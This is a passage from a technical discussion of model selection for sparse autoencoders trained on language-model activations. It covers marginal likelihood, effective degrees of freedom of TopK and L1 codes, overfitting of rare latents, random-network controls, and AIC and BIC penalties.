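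The independence assumptions are wrong too. Lubana and colleagues found that the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80 percent of the variance of an activation. The number of dimensions needed to describe activations also grew with position in the text, so one prior rate is unlikely to suit both early and late tokens. In image models, Mencattini and colleagues found that neighbouring patches predicted an activation better than random patches from the same image. An SAE that included this spatial dependence recovered the true concepts better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. Treating dependent tokens as independent also overstates the evidence for a latent.

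Dependence between latents can lead to the wrong dictionary even when there is plenty of data. In the example with three colours and three shapes, the six true latents are each on for a third of the inputs. Under independent on/off priors, encoding which of them are on takes an average of 3.82 nats per input. The nine composite latents are each on for a ninth of the inputs and take 3.14 nats. Both dictionaries leave only the noise unexplained. With enough inputs, the difference of 0.68 nats per input outweighs the penalty for three more columns, and the composite dictionary has the higher marginal likelihood. A prior that included the rule that each input has one colour and one shape would remove this advantage, but an analyst would first have to know the rule.

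One reply is to treat σ² as a tolerance. Vafaii and colleagues describe the noise as variation that the selected columns do not explain, and an analyst can decide how much of it to accept. For example, they might choose the largest error that barely changes the language model's predictions and estimate the rates with σ² fixed at that level. This is sensible, and a tolerance is easier to interpret than λ. But the analyst still has to choose the tolerance, and the false independence assumption remains.

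### Whether marginal likelihood tracks prediction

Lotfi and colleagues raised a broader objection in 2022, in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were under the prior, which is different from how well the trained model will predict new data. The difference is clear when the total is written as a series of predictions:

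$$\log p(x_1,\ldots,x_N) = \sum_{i=1}^N \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

The early terms depend heavily on the prior because the model has been fitted to almost no data by then. A user who already has a trained dictionary cares only about the later terms.

For an SAE, the early terms can matter even with 500 million tokens, because a rare latent still has few examples. Suppose a latent improves the log likelihood by 3 nats on each of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 3,000 nats. Making the prior on the 768 entries of its column 100 times as wide raises the penalty for the column by about 768 × ln 100, or 3,500 nats. The wider prior could reverse the decision to keep the latent, although it would hardly change the column learned from those 1,000 tokens.

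Some of this sensitivity is avoidable. If all columns have length one, a uniform prior over their directions has no width to choose. Lotfi and colleagues also propose a conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the terms for the earliest data. The objection is much weaker when the analyst uses marginal likelihood to set a few shared quantities, such as a common rate π, because every token helps determine them. Comparing dictionary widths is less reliable because the result depends on many rare latents.

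Another option is to keep the trained dictionary fixed and compute the likelihood of new activations, averaging over the codes. Berkes and colleagues mention held-out likelihood as an alternative to their Bayesian comparison. Extra latents that copy noise can lower held-out reconstruction error but do not raise this likelihood, because it averages over codes drawn from the prior instead of using the code that fits best. The likelihood would still be higher with composite latents in the example with colours and shapes, and a loose bound could still distort the ranking. No published study seems to use this method to choose the width of a language-model SAE.

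## Effective degrees of freedom and overfitting

A dictionary overfits when it fits noise in its training activations and so reconstructs new activations less accurately. This loss of accuracy can be measured on held-out data after training, or predicted from the effective degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. For a penalised curve, the effective degrees of freedom equal the trace of the matrix that maps the data to the fitted values. That formula fails for an SAE because the data also determine which coefficients are nonzero.

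### Covariance and optimism

Suppose n observations consist of fixed means plus noise, y = μ + ε, where the noise entries are uncorrelated and have variance σ². A fitting method turns y into fitted values ŷ. Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, uses the standard general definition:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

A method that returns the data unchanged has n degrees of freedom. A method that fits every observation with the overall average has one degree of freedom, because each of the n observations contributes 1/n of its own fitted value. *Degrees of Freedom* (Wang, Zhao and Fan, 2023) shows that averaging each observation with its k − 1 nearest neighbours gives n/k degrees of freedom.

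Now test the fit on new observations y′ with the same means but fresh noise. The fresh noise has nothing to do with ŷ, so the expected test error is nσ² + E‖μ − ŷ‖². The training error contains the same two terms, but the fit has absorbed some of the old noise, which lowers the error by twice the total covariance. Statisticians call the difference optimism:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert y' - \hat y\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\lVert y - \hat y\rVert^2 = 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{df}$$

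This holds for any fitting method, so an analyst who knows σ² and the degrees of freedom can estimate the test error without a test set.

### Why searching uses degrees of freedom

The lasso is a regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Best-subset selection penalises the number of nonzero coefficients and fits those coefficients by ordinary least squares. Both methods use the data to select variables, but they differ greatly in flexibility.

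Suppose a single observation y is pure noise with variance 1, and the lasso and subset selection both set the fit to zero unless y lies beyond ±1. Beyond that threshold, the lasso moves y towards zero by 1, while subset selection leaves it unchanged. Both give a nonzero fit 32 percent of the time, but the lasso has 0.32 degrees of freedom and subset selection has 0.80. The slope of the fit is the same for both. Subset selection has more degrees of freedom because its fitted value also jumps by 1 at each threshold, which increases its covariance with y.

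*On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso* (2007) proves that, for normal noise and a fixed penalty, the lasso's degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends this to problems with more predictors than observations, as with an overcomplete dictionary. If the active columns are linearly dependent, *Degrees of freedom in lasso problems* (2011) replaces their number with their rank. Selecting variables fits some noise, but shrinking the coefficients offsets this exactly. The exact offset is specific to the lasso and no longer holds when an L2 penalty is added.

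Best-subset selection has no shrinkage to offset the search. For perpendicular predictors of length one, Tibshirani derives

$$\mathrm{df} = \mathbb{E}|A| + \frac{t}{\sigma}\sum_j\left[\phi\Big(\frac{t-\beta_j}{\sigma}\Big)+\phi\Big(\frac{t+\beta_j}{\sigma}\Big)\right]$$

where |A| is the number of selected variables, t is the threshold, $\beta_j$ is a true coefficient and φ is the standard normal density. The second term is the cost of the search. With 100 useless predictors and t = σ, the method selects about 32 of them and spends another 48 degrees of freedom on finding them.

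No such formula exists for correlated predictors, so Tibshirani simulated 100 data sets with 20 observations and 10 predictors in two correlated groups. When subset selection kept just under 3 variables on average, it had about 9 degrees of freedom. If σ² is 1, its training error is then about 18 lower than its test error, rather than the 6 expected from counting the selected variables. The lasso's degrees of freedom matched the number of variables it selected throughout.

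The search adds few degrees of freedom when one set of variables clearly fits best. In another of Tibshirani's examples, ten of 100 coefficients are eight times as large as the noise and the rest are zero. When the threshold selects ten variables, the method finds the same ten every time, and the search adds almost no degrees of freedom. If the threshold instead selects five on average, many sets of five fit about equally well, and the search adds more than 30. This is a second reason to avoid an L0 that is too low, besides the mixed latents that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found.

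### Equal L0 does not mean equal flexibility

For a single token, the d entries of the activation serve as the observations and the decoder columns as the predictors. If the dictionary is fixed, finding the code that minimises the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty is a lasso problem with non-negative coefficients. TopK is closer to best-subset selection, since it keeps k values without shrinking them.

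Suppose a dictionary for GPT-2 had only 768 columns, perpendicular and of length one, and the activation were pure noise with variance 1. With 64 active latents, L1 coding has 64 degrees of freedom, or one per active latent. TopK reproduces the 64 largest values exactly, so its degrees of freedom are the expected sum of their squares, which is about 227, or about 3.5 per active latent.

Selecting the best-matching column from a wider dictionary uses more degrees of freedom. With k = 1 and 16,384 nearly uncorrelated columns, selecting the column that best matches pure noise uses about 16 degrees of freedom, and doubling the width raises this to about 17. An L1 code with one active latent on average uses one degree of freedom at either width.

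An analyst who counts each TopK latent as one parameter could therefore choose far too many latents. In the example with 768 columns, a penalty of 2σ² per latent would keep every value above 1.41σ. About 60 values would exceed this threshold even though the activation contains no signal, and the correct degrees of freedom would give zero as the best number of latents.

The same reasoning applies to other designs that remove shrinkage, such as gated and JumpReLU SAEs. Removing shrinkage improves reconstruction, but shrinkage also offsets the degrees of freedom added by searching for which variables to use. In Tibshirani's simulation, refitting the lasso's chosen variables by least squares gave more degrees of freedom than the lasso, though fewer than best-subset selection. Comparing reconstruction errors at equal L0 may therefore make designs without shrinkage look better than they are.

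How much this matters for language models depends on how clearly the active latents stand out from the others. Baker and Li's measurements suggest they may not stand out much, since the last latent kept and the first one dropped were very close in their small model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty gave more similar dictionaries across random starts than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This fits the idea that TopK is more flexible, but only indirectly, because it concerns the learned dictionary and not the code for one token.

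### Measuring the flexibility of an encoder

An SAE's encoder is neither a lasso nor a subset search. Both of those methods solve a new optimisation problem for each activation and take the overlaps between columns into account. The encoder applies fixed weights once. TopK keeps the latents with the largest encoder outputs, which need not be the set of k columns with the lowest reconstruction error. (With perpendicular columns of length one and the decoder's transpose as encoder, the methods do coincide, which is why the calculation with 768 columns was possible.)

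Stein's lemma offers a way to measure the encoder's flexibility. For normal noise and a fit without jumps, the covariance definition equals the expected divergence, which is the sum of the slopes of each fitted value with respect to its own observation. For a ReLU SAE this sum has a simple form:

$$\mathrm{div}\,\hat x = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} e_j^{\mathsf T} w_j$$

Here $e_j$ is the encoder's weight vector for latent $j$ and $w_j is the corresponding decoder column. If they are equal unit vectors, each active latent contributes one degree of freedom. Training can make their inner product larger or smaller than one, so even two ReLU SAEs with the same L0 can differ in flexibility.

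For larger networks, nobody can write the divergence down so easily. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) estimates it by adding a tiny random vector to the input, taking the dot product of that vector with the change in the output, and dividing by the squared size of the step. The estimate then goes into Stein's unbiased risk estimate (SURE), which predicts how far the fitted values are from the true means:

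$$\mathrm{SURE} = \lVert y-\hat y\rVert^2 - n\sigma^2 + 2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{div}\,\hat y$$

*Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator* (2018) uses this quantity to train image-denoising networks without clean images. *Local Behavior of Sparse Analysis Regularization* (Vaiter, Deledalle and colleagues, 2012) uses it for a problem closer to this one, choosing λ for an L1 penalty with a fixed overcomplete dictionary.

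SURE in this form does not work for TopK or JumpReLU, because their outputs jump when a latent turns on. *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (Mikkelsen and Hansen, 2016) proves that, for such estimators, the degrees of freedom equal the expected divergence plus a term for the jumps. When a method first selects variables and then fits them, the divergence generally covers only the fitting, and the jumps account for the selection. In the TopK example, the divergence is 64, and the other 163 degrees of freedom come from the jumps.

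For the lasso followed by least squares, Mikkelsen and Hansen found a way to estimate the missing term:

$$\mathrm{df} = \mathrm{df}_S - \lambda\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{df}_S}{\partial\lambda}$$

where $\mathrm{df}_S$ is the expected divergence. If a slightly higher threshold would remove many variables, many of them are borderline and the search cost is high. In their simulations, the resulting risk estimate was more accurate than cross-validation. A similar count of borderline latents might work for JumpReLU, but the formula's proof does not cover a trained encoder.

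It is safer to go back to the covariance itself. Wang and colleagues simulate many data sets with the same means, refit the model to each, and compute the covariance between the noisy data and the fitted values. For a trained SAE, an analyst could add R noise vectors $\delta_r$ with variance σ² to an activation and compute

$$\widehat{\mathrm{df}}(x) = \frac{1}{R\sigma^2}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\delta_r^{\mathsf T}\big[\hat x(x+\delta_r)-\hat x(x)\big]$$

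This only requires running the SAE, and it includes the jumps as long as the noise is large enough to often push latents across their thresholds. Averaging over many tokens would show whether a TopK SAE uses more degrees of freedom than a ReLU SAE with the same L0. No published study seems to have made this measurement on a language-model SAE.

The measurement would still not be enough to choose L0, because the user also has to supply σ², which for an SAE is a tolerance. As σ² approaches zero, SURE becomes the plain reconstruction error, which favours the largest k. *Noise2Score* (2021) adds that the results depend critically on the settings of the random-probe method, and that the formula is specific to the assumed type of noise.

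### How well the data determine the dictionary

The degrees of freedom so far describe the code for one token, with the dictionary held fixed. They don't measure overfitting of the dictionary itself. The code can easily absorb noise because it has 64 active entries to reproduce 768 numbers, but the dictionary is less prone to this because all 500 million tokens share it.

On average, the training data are ample for estimating the dictionary. If the 12.6 million decoder weights in the GPT-2 example behaved like regression coefficients, test error would exceed training error by about 0.007 percent of the noise variance. The average latent fires on 1.95 million tokens and has only 768 decoder weights to estimate.

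A latent that fires once per million tokens has only 500 examples from which to learn its direction. Suppose its strength on those tokens has mean square τ², everything else in the activation is independent noise, and training somehow knows when the latent should fire and how strongly. The least-squares estimate of its direction from n examples then has a cosine similarity with the true one of about

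$$\left(1+\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

As before, each entry of the activation has variance one and the SAE explains half of that variance, so σ² = 0.5. If 64 perpendicular latents share the explained half equally, τ² is 6. The table shows the cosine and the average reduction in squared error on the tokens where the latent fires.

| Firing rate | Firings in 500 million tokens | Cosine | Reduction, training tokens | Reduction, new tokens |
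|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 256 | 1.95 million | 1.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 6.08 | 5.92 |
| 1 in 1 million | 500 | 0.94 | 6.77 | 5.23 |
| 1 in 10 million | 50 | 0.66 | 13.68 | −1.68 |

A latent with 500 firings is still quite accurate, but one with 50 fits the training data very well and makes new reconstructions worse. The break-even point is dσ²/τ² = 64 firings, or one per 7.8 million tokens. In a run of this length, almost every latent that counts as live under Gao and colleagues' 10-million-token rule would fire more often than that. With 5 million training tokens, the break-even rate would be one firing per 78,000 tokens, and many more latents would fall below it.

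The true requirement is probably higher, because training must also learn when the latent fires. It can search through millions of tokens for a group that happens to share some noise, and this search adds to overfitting as it does in subset selection. A weak latent also needs more examples. With τ² = 0.5, the break-even point rises from 64 to 768 firings.

Published theory is of limited help in finding the exact number. *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2014) proves a lower bound on the error of any learning method. Per column, the bound is inversely proportional to the number of firings times τ²/σ², as in the formula above. But at the sparsity of the GPT-2 example, the proof requires about 250,000 dimensions, and the example has 768. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) shows that on the order of dm³ samples are enough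 for the training loss to have a local minimum near the true dictionary. Ignoring constants, that is about 3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, compared with 17,900 from Sakata and Kabashima's formula.

Rare latents matter for the choice of width because a wider dictionary adds mostly rare latents, at least when features are single directions, as in the simplest case of Michaud and colleagues. These latents barely affect the average test error. In the example, a latent that fires once per million tokens accounts for about eight billionths of the total variance. If a thousand of them contributed nothing, the explained variance would fall by less than 0.001 percentage points. To detect overfitting, an analyst should instead compare how much each latent reduces the error on the training tokens and on the new tokens where it fires.

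### What good reconstruction misses

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) tests how much data SAEs need by training four designs on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million activations. Compared with the 500-million-activation runs, reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million and generally very close with 25 or 50 million. The training pipeline uses each activation once, so the loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is already a kind of test error, and the usual gap between training and test loss hardly arises.

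The latents took much longer to settle. After 5 million training tokens, only 2 percent of the latents in a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B had a strict match in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 50 million, 29 percent did. More data did not consistently improve SAEBench results. For example, runs on less data often had less absorption than the largest run.

A shortage of examples probably explains little of this mismatch. At the firing rates of the GPT-2 example, an average latent would fire about 20,000 times in 5 million tokens, for which the formula above gives a cosine of 0.998. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on a fraction of the data converges to the same latents as a full run, but only if training reaches the best solution and that solution is unique. The failure of one or both of these conditions seems a more likely cause of the mismatch.

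Experiments with known features support this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct width and L0. When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. No feature was rare, so a lack of examples of particular features does not explain the failure. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents in each sample leaves less room for other solutions. So a flexible code for each token does not necessarily lead to a worse dictionary.

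When the features' frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, so the explained variance did not reflect the loss of the rare ones.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes how this can happen during training. In a synthetic problem with 256 features, the reconstruction error fell sharply within a few thousand updates, while the L1 penalty turned the dictionary columns towards the true features only slowly and incompletely. Stopping when the reconstruction error levelled off would have produced a poor dictionary.

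Rare features are sometimes recoverable. On synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and 16,384 features, Vafaii and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.95 out of 1 for the rarest quarter of features after 50 million tokens. The F1 score penalizes both missed detections and false alarms.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) finds that frequency also affects reconstruction in real models, with error falling as a short token sequence becomes more common. The most common tokens have their own latents, while rarer ones share latents with tokens of similar meaning. Sharing may be a sensible use of limited width, but it means the average error mainly reflects reconstruction of common text.

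### Dictionaries that memorise

At the sparse extreme, a dictionary can store its training examples instead of features. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained small networks on limited datasets. The networks stored individual data points in superposition when they had few examples, and features when they had more. Test error peaked between the two regimes, a pattern called double descent. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) describes similar memorisation in autoencoders that learn to remove noise from images. When these have enough capacity for the training set, their weights can contain the training images, and each training image produces a code with a distinctive spike.

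An ordinary SAE trained on language is unlikely to overfit in this way because it has many tokens per latent, about 30,000 for an SAE with 16,384 latents trained on 500 million tokens. The risk grows with very wide dictionaries and small datasets, which are more common outside language models. It would be worth checking for overfitting in SAEs such as the clinical and medical-imaging ones from the earlier sweeps.

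Held-out reconstruction error can also miss this problem, because SAEs with the same test error can learn very different latents. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) compared SAEs that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same test error. The narrow dictionaries with many active latents learned small fragments. Dictionaries with intermediate width and sparsity learned strokes that could be part of several digits. The widest and sparsest dictionaries learned near copies of whole digits from the dataset.

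### Controls with random networks

Another way to look for spurious structure is to train SAEs on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its untrained starting point and with versions whose weights they replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a stricter control, they fed the trained model a new random vector at every token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

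They trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on 100 million tokens. For a sample of latents, one language model wrote an explanation of when each latent fires, and they tested how well a language model could use that explanation to identify the tokens where the latent fired. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the largest they tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the random-vector control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random networks.

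The latents from a random network would work on new text too, because they respond to real regularities in language, so this is not overfitting in the sense of optimism. A random network still maps the same word to similar activations, and Heap and colleagues show with small examples that it can preserve or even increase the sparse structure of its input. The SAE may describe that structure correctly, but it would be a mistake to attribute the structure to the network's training.

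Heap and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with results more favourable to SAEs. In one, the same kind of score clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. In the other, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. Their own results partly agree, since the smaller random networks scored relatively poorly. They also found that the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires separates trained from random models better. This entropy rose in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract latents, but stayed low in random models because most of their latents fired on one or a few particular tokens. They conclude only that high average scores do not prove that SAEs capture what trained models have learned.

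Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values, or let each decoder column move only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stayed at 0.8 or above. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, these restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
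| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is a weaker control than it sounds, because a column with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, which is enough to learn a good deal. The fully frozen versions are stronger controls, although training still adjusts the other half of the SAE. Still, the results show that these scores distinguish poorly between a good dictionary and a mediocre one.

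*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such controls into a hypothesis test. The analyst computes a score for the real network, repeats the procedure on many randomised networks, and checks how often they score at least as high. In principle, one could extend this to model selection by choosing the width and sparsity at which the real network's score exceeds the randomised networks' scores by the most.

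The existing scores may not be sensitive enough to choose dictionary size and sparsity. Heap and colleagues repeated their comparison of trained and random networks on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with dictionaries from 16 to 128 times the size of the activation and k at 16 and 32, and their conclusion did not change. If trained and random networks score alike at every setting, the difference between their scores cannot identify the best setting. Token entropy might work better, but a rule that maximised it would need a safeguard, because the random-vector control, which has no consistent words, also had high entropy.

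## AIC and BIC as rules for dictionary width

The simplest rules for choosing the size of a model add a charge for every parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both work this way. For a model with p parameters, n observations and maximised likelihood $\hat L$, they are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\log\hat L + 2p, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\log\hat L + p\log n$$

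and the analyst selects the model with the lowest score. Halving both formulas gives the charges in nats: p for AIC and (p/2) log n for BIC.

AIC estimates how well a model will predict. *Conditional Model Selection in Mixed-Effects Models with cAIC4* (Säfken, Rügamer and colleagues, 2018) presents it as a correction for optimism, measured in log likelihood instead of squared error. For well-behaved models and large samples, the correction is about p nats, where p is the number of parameters. With normal noise of known variance, AIC is the earlier optimism formula with p in place of the degrees of freedom.

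BIC approximates the log marginal likelihood. Drton and Plummer (2013) explain in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* why its penalty contains log n. In the Laplace approximation to the integral, the curvature at the peak is proportional to n, so the plausible range of each parameter shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. With p parameters, the integral therefore contains a factor of $n^{-p/2}$, whose logarithm, $-\frac{p}{2}\log n$, is the penalty. BIC keeps this penalty and the maximized log likelihood. It drops the remaining terms, including the effect of the prior, because they stay bounded as n grows.

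If the true model is among the candidates, the probability that BIC selects it approaches one as the sample size n grows. *Model selection for stochastic dynamics* (2025) explains that AIC lacks this property because its penalty per parameter does not increase with n.

### The price of one latent

In the GPT-2 example, an extra latent adds 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and one offset, or 1,537 parameters. AIC charges 1,537 nats for it. With 500 million tokens, BIC charges 1,537/2 × ln(500 million), or about 15,400 nats. The latent has to earn this back on the tokens where it fires:

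| Firings in 500 million tokens | Gain needed per firing, AIC | Gain needed per firing, BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.1 nats | 31 nats |
| 5,000 | 0.31 | 3.1 |
| 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 1.95 million (the average) | 0.0008 | 0.008 |

Both rules keep a latent only if its number of firings times its average gain in log-likelihood per firing reaches a minimum. If reconstruction errors are normal with variance σ², lowering the squared error by s raises the log-likelihood by s/(2σ²) nats. With σ² = 0.5 and a reduction of 6 per firing, as in the earlier overfitting example, the gain is 6 nats per firing. BIC keeps such a latent if it fires at least 2,570 times, or once per 195,000 tokens, and AIC keeps it if it fires at least 256 times.

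AIC also gives the earlier break-even point of 64 firings for the decoder column alone. At that point, the column lowers the training error by 12 per firing, for a total gain of 768 nats, which equals AIC's penalty for the column's 768 weights.

Gao and colleagues' scaling law gives a rough estimate of the width each rule would select. If the analyst re-estimates the noise variance at every width, the log likelihood per token rises by 384 times the fall in the logarithm of the error. At 16,384 latents and k = 64, adding one latent raises the log likelihood of the whole dataset by about 1.3 million nats, nearly 90 times the BIC penalty for that latent. The gain from another latent shrinks to the size of the penalty at about 970,000 latents for BIC and 7.5 million for AIC. The law's coefficients describe GPT-4, so these widths are accurate only to an order of magnitude, but they suggest that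 neither rule would reject the dictionaries people usually train as too wide.

### What the parameter count leaves out

The AIC and BIC penalties don't depend on k. TopK SAEs of the same width with k = 32 and k = 64 have the same number of parameters, so the one that reconstructs better scores better on both criteria, and that is nearly always the one with the larger k. AIC and BIC can therefore help choose the width only after some other method has fixed the sparsity.

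Leaving out the codes is a more serious omission. BIC's penalty for all 16,384 latents is only half a nat per token. Doubling the width from 16,384 improves the fit by about 30 nats per token according to the scaling law, but at the same L0 it lowers the log prior by about 44 nats per token under the spike-and-slab prior. Ignoring the codes therefore leads to a choice of nearly a million latents, whereas including them would rule out even the first doubling. The penalty for the codes is smaller if the new latents overlap so much with the old ones that the data don't determine which are active.

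Statisticians had a similar problem when selecting variables for regression. BIC's penalty does not account for the number of candidate models, and *The Pivotal Information Criterion* (2026) cites this as the motivation for an extended BIC. In a sparse autoencoder, there are about $e^{416}$ ways to choose 64 latents from 16,384 for a single token.

*Model-based Sparse Coding beyond Gaussian Independent Model* (2021) proposes a BIC that counts the active code entries as well as the dictionary entries, and multiplies the total by the logarithm of the number of data values. In the GPT-2 example, the penalty for each active entry would be ½ ln(500 million × 768), or 13.3 nats, more than twice the average gain of 6 nats from an active latent. This penalty seems too high, because only the 768 numbers of one token carry information about that entry. Using 768 as the sample size reduces the penalty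 to 3.3 nats.

### The wrong sample size

The same difficulty affects the penalty for a rare latent's weights. BIC assumes that every token adds information about every parameter, but a latent's decoder column affects the likelihood only on tokens where the latent fires. If the relevant sample size is 500 firings instead of 500 million tokens, the penalty falls from 15,400 nats to about 4,800. In theory BIC may drop this difference because it stays the same as the data grow, but here it is more than two thirds of the 15,400 nats.

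BIC also assumes independent observations, whereas neighbouring tokens are strongly dependent, as Lubana and colleagues found. *The Effective Sample Size in Bayesian Information Criterion* (2022) describes a correction by Jones for data that come in clusters, such as pupils within schools. For each cluster, the analyst inverts the correlation matrix of the observations and adds up its entries. If r observations all have correlation ρ with each other, the sum is

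$$\frac{r}{1+(r-1)\rho}$$

Suppose the 500 million tokens come from documents of 1,000 tokens each, with ρ = 0.1. Each document then counts as about ten independent tokens, for a total of 5 million, and BIC's penalty per latent falls to about 11,800 nats.

Correcting only the penalty would make matters worse, because a lower penalty admits more latents. The log likelihood also treats every token as independent evidence, so dependence between tokens inflates the gain too, by a factor of up to about 100 in this example. If the analyst corrects the penalty and also divides the gain by 100, a latent with 50,000 firings needs a gain of about 24 nats per firing to be admitted, instead of 0.31. This adjustment is crude, because the correlation that matters is between the latent's gains on different tokens, which nobody seems to have measured. The gain is most suspect when all of a latent's firings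 come from a few near-identical documents.

### Marginal and conditional AIC

The number of codes grows with the number of tokens, so they don't behave like ordinary parameters. Mixed models have the same problem with random effects, and in 2005 Vaida and Blanchard proposed separate criteria for two kinds of prediction. The marginal AIC concerns new clusters, whose random effects are new draws. The conditional AIC concerns new observations from the same clusters, whose random effects stay the same. In the form that Säfken and colleagues give for normal data with known noise variance, the conditional AIC is

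$$-2\log f(y \mid \hat u) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}\left(\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial y}\right)$$

where $\hat u$ contains the estimated random effects and the trace is the effective degrees of freedom.

Greven and Kneib showed in 2010 that the trace must allow for λ having been estimated from the same data. The model with ten coefficients shows the effect of ignoring this. Let S be the sum of the ten squared raw estimates, which was 30 earlier. Setting all coefficients to zero gives a score of S. Estimating their shared variance leaves a residual of 100/S and, if λ counts as fixed, uses 10 − 100/S degrees of freedom, for a score of 20 − 100/S. This is below S whenever the estimated variance is positive, so the criterion would keep the coefficients in every such case, which with pure noise would be 44 percent of the time.

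Letting λ depend on the data adds 20/S degrees of freedom. The criterion then keeps the coefficients only if S exceeds 16.3, which happens about 9 percent of the time with pure noise. The marginal AIC is slightly stricter, with a threshold of 17.7, consistent with Greven and Kneib's finding that it tends to favour models without random effects.

People usually train a dictionary to use on new text, where every token has a new code, so the marginal version, which averages the likelihood over the codes, fits the purpose better. *Variational Estimation for Multidimensional Generalized Partial Credit Model* (2024) uses a marginal criterion to choose how many abilities to use in explaining answers to a test. It replaces the likelihood with a variational lower bound and counts the parameters of the test items but not the test-takers' scores. The equivalent for an SAE would count the dictionary's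 parameters but not the codes.

The bound is the weak point. In the earlier example with duplicated latents, doubling the width changed the bound's error by 44 nats per token, while BIC's penalty for doubling the dictionary is half a nat. The choice of width would therefore depend mainly on the quality of the approximation, and the parameter penalty would hardly matter.

Conditional AIC avoids the integral but requires the degrees of freedom of every code. The trace understates these for TopK because it leaves out the jumps. Zheng, Cadigan and Thorson (2024) offer two general methods for mixed models in *A unifying theory for the evaluation of conditional Akaike information*, but the one they recommend treats the random effects as normally distributed, a poor description of codes that are nearly always zero.

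### Unused and duplicate latents

BIC's derivation also requires a single best set of parameters, with a quadratic peak in the likelihood around it. An SAE with surplus latents violates this because different parameters can give the same fit. For example, the decoder column of a latent that never fires can point in any direction, and the combined activation of two identical latents can be divided between them in any proportion.

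Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls such models singular and lists neural networks among them. For singular models, the negative log marginal likelihood is approximately

$$nL_n(w_0) + \kappa\log n$$

where $nL_n(w_0)$ is the negative log likelihood at the parameters closest to the truth, and κ (Watanabe writes λ) is the learning coefficient. In a regular model κ is p/2, and with a smooth, positive prior it is never larger.

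Suppose a model contains the product ab of two parameters, and the true product is zero. The fit is perfect whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. The settings near a cross take up a larger share of the prior than those near a point, and κ is 1/2 instead of 1.

Drton and Plummer demonstrate the effect with a mixture of two normal distributions, which has three parameters. They simulated the marginal likelihood at sample sizes n from 50 to 100. When the data came from two groups, twice the log marginal likelihood, relative to the true distribution, fell by 2.98 for each unit of log n, close to BIC's prediction of 3. When the data came from a single normal distribution, it fell by 1.62, close to the theoretical value of 1.5. BIC's penalty is therefore about twice as large as it should be when the second component is unnecessary.

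For an unused latent the discrepancy can be far larger. In the spike-and-slab model, suppose the prior on a latent's firing rate is uniform between 0 and 1. The prior probability that the rate is below one in 500 million is then one in 500 million, and at such rates there is a good chance that the latent never fires in the dataset. Adding the latent therefore lowers the log marginal likelihood by at most ln(500 million) + 1, or about 21 nats. The BIC penalty for the latent's 768 decoder weights and firing rate would be 7,700 nats. Since the marginal likelihood hardly penalises dead latents, an analyst who uses BIC should count only the live ones.

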